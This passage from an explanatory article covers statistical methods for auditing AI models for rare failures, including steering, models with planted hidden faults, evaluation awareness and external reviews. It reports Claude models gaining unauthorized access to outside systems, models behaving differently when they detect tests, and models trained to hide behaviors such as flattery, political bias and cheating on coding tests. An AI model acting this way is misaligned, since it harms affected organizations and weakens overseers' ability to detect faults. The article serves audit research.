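so the company needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Its 10,000 questions would have missed the problem entirely 37% of the time. If 30,000 prompts produce no failure, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, but a bot that answers a million questions a year could still give out nearly 100 addresses.

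Finding out when the failure happens takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> at the 0.05 level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

prompts. If the bot gives out addresses three times as often when a customer is angry, the company needs about 78,000 prompts from angry customers and 78,000 from others. It would then expect about 23 failures in the first group and 8 in the second.

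| Usual failure rate | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Prompts per group to detect a tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 760 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 7.8 million |

These figures assume that the company tests one hypothesis and that every label is correct. If it tested 100 hypotheses and divided its significance cut-off by 100 to compensate, it would need about 187,000 prompts per group instead of 78,000. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of sound answers, it would raise about 600 false alarms in a set of 30,000 answers with roughly three real failures, so people would have to reread every flagged answer.

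Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search for rare failures. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company found a fourth incident in transcripts the scan had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

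The first scan found one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the last found one per 120 million. The first rate is more useful for predicting what Claude will do if someone accidentally connects it to the internet, because that scan covered only transcripts where Anthropic thought internet access was possible. In most of the last scan's 481 million transcripts, Claude had no chance to reach the internet. An auditor who reports a rate for a rare failure should therefore say what kind of prompt it was measured on.

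Some researchers hope to avoid needing so many samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that the Alignment Research Center wants to use the structure a model learned in training to estimate how often it will fail, even if nobody has seen it fail. This is a long-term research goal, and auditors can't use such estimates yet.

### Failures produced by steering

An auditor can find rare failures sooner by steering the model towards them. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) does this on both sides of a conversation. One model plays the user and adjusts its approach based on what worked before. A program shifts the target model's word choices towards those that are plausible both when the model behaves normally and when it is instructed to misbehave.

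They tested four small models on eight behaviors, including an unprompted fixation on goblins. Steering produced more of the behavior than ordinary sampling in 30 of the 32 pairs of model and behavior. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%.

The score measures how strongly the behavior appears in 100 scenarios that another model wrote to bring it out, so it doesn't mean the model encourages self-harm in 51% of conversations. Steering also changes the probabilities of the answers, so a bad answer produced by steering shows only that at least one such answer is possible. The model's normal failure rate is the total probability of all the bad answers it could give. Even if the individual words in the steered answer are as likely as those in an ordinary answer, we still don't know how many other bad answers there are or how likely they are in total.

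Skapars and Manino also counted how many ordinary samples it took to match the score of one steered sample. For six combinations of model and behavior, the number ranged from 11 to 898. For political bias in Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the score by 48 points, and it took 63 ordinary samples to match it. For self-harm encouragement in the same model, steering raised the score by 44 points, but it took 898 samples to match it. An auditor therefore can't convert a steered score into a failure rate.

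With steering, every model produced at least a few transcripts with the maximum score for each behavior. If every model can produce every failure, knowing that a failure is possible won't help a company choose between models. The company needs to know how often each model fails in ordinary use.

Like hard prompts, steering can create misleading patterns, for example if it works better on questions about deliveries. The company can still use steered failures to teach a judge what to look for, and it can check whether any pattern in them also appears in unsteered answers.

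### Models with planted faults

Planted faults can also show how many an auditor misses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behavior in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behavior. They then used two kinds of further training to discourage the models from admitting it.

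An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

How the researchers planted the behavior mattered even more. The agent's success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviors. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who tried a tool only on the easiest type would be far too confident in it.

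At these detection rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose half of all models have one and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of faults, a model that passes still has a 30% chance of having one. If it detects 22.2%, the chance is 44%, compared with 50% before the audit.

The agent often had the right evidence but wrote the wrong hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Other agents read summaries of conversations from an automated auditing tool and asked many of their questions about ideas from those summaries, such as self-preservation. They overlooked behaviors that an agent with only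 chat access would normally have found.

It isn't clear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so faults from ordinary training may be harder to find. But nobody trained the support bot to hide its invented refund policies, and they show up in its ordinary answers. The models with planted faults also kept any quirks Llama already had, so an agent could find a real fault and get no credit for it. The detection rates are most useful for comparing tools and may not apply to a particular commercial model.

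### When the model notices the test

A model that recognizes tests can make a true hypothesis look false or a false one look true. Suppose a bot never invents policies when it classifies a question as a test, but does so in 10% of its other answers. If adding a deadline makes the questions sound artificial, the bot might classify 60% of the deadline questions as tests, compared with 20% of the originals. It would then invent policies in 4% of its answers to the deadline questions and 8% of its answers to the originals, and the company would wrongly conclude that deadlines make the bot more reliable.

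Anthropic tracks this problem in its automated audits. A model with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores how much the target model's awareness of being tested shaped something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to connect this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the results or in which direction.

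A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it believes someone is watching, or it may take more risks because it believes nothing is real. In the security incidents, Claude broke into real systems after its instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

An auditor can measure how signs of a test affect a model by giving it the same task with and without them and comparing how often it fails. The auditor can also compare the model's test results with its behavior in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists several methods that could be compared in this way, including fixed tests, monitoring of models in use inside the company, and simulated deployment. If a failure is common in real use but absent from the fixed tests, the tests are a poor guide to it, whether or not the model recognized them.

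### What outside reviewers found missing

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behavior. The reviewers tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

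Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. Context-dependent misalignment is a failure mode in the sense used here, and searching for hypotheses is one way to look for it. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from unknown cases is low, but acknowledges as a limitation that some may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

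METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found more specific gaps. It noted that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behavior, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, no result can clearly refute the claim. The reviewers also knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

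In May, METR (2026) published a second review, on the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had judged this risk very low, relying partly on a small staff survey in which it counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing. METR has since gained much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

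Deeper access doesn't guarantee that the public will see more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It could also disagree publicly, as it did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it accepted that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

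Time is another constraint. METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 and an evaluation of Mythos 5.1 12 weeks later. By mid-November, cheema was writing about Mythos 5.2. METR had ten business days of access to run its own tests on Mythos 5.1, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew of earlier models. Testing whether a condition triples a 1-in-10,000 failure rate would have taken 15,600 answers a day for all ten days. That might be possible for short answers, but not for tasks that take a model hours.

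Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a model just before release is too late to prevent harm it causes inside the company during development. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that regularly assessing a whole company looked much more promising than assessing one model when it is released.

Regular audits take less work if the auditor keeps the hypotheses that have already passed. By the new definition, the support bot invents policies in 20% of its answers to refund questions and 2.5% of its other answers. When the company updates the bot, about 60 new questions of each kind should usually be enough to show whether a gap that large still exists, though the auditor will still have to search for new faults from scratch.

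### What the audit report should disclose

Readers need seven pieces of information to judge a hypothesis about a model. For each one, the table shows what the support-bot company could write about its refund rule and where current practice supplies it.

| Item | What the company could write | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt bank | 10,000 questions from the bot's own customers, one answer to each | Pope and colleagues describe theirs and give results for each bank. OpenAI's replayed traffic is private |
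| Number of hypotheses tried | Every sentence tested, including the first definition of a refund question | Pope and colleagues report it, and Madras and colleagues build it into their test |
| Judge error | Catches 95% of invented policies and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, mostly on refund questions | Partly supplied. Skapars and Manino report close agreement between two model judges, but these may share errors |
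| Lock-box result | None yet for the new definition | Ludwig and Mullainathan supply one. Madras and colleagues' new prompts serve a similar purpose |
| Novelty baseline | Not new: a language model guessed it in 19 of 20 lists | *Would this change your answer?* supplies one for four known cases |
| Edit test | None for refunds, which are hard to remove from a question. Adding deadlines had no clear effect | Arcuschin and colleagues edit single features, and Yang and colleagues add neutral edits |
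| Model version and expiry | The bot as it was during the audit. Expires when the company changes the model, its instructions or the handbook | Anthropic gives its risk reports a coverage date. Its report on Opus 4.6 also listed the claims that must hold for the assessment to cover later models |

Research papers are the best source for the first two items, and developers' risk reports for the last. Reporting of judge error is often incomplete because researchers compare one model's labels with another's instead of with people's. Novelty baselines and edit tests with a neutral comparison seem hardest to find in audits.

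For a rare failure, the company should also state the highest rate that its data can't rule out. For example, finding no leaked addresses in 10,000 answers is compatible with a leak rate of about 3 in 10,000.

Staff wrote the new refund rule after rereading the validation questions, so the company still has to fill in the lock-box row before it publishes the rule's AUC of 0.75.
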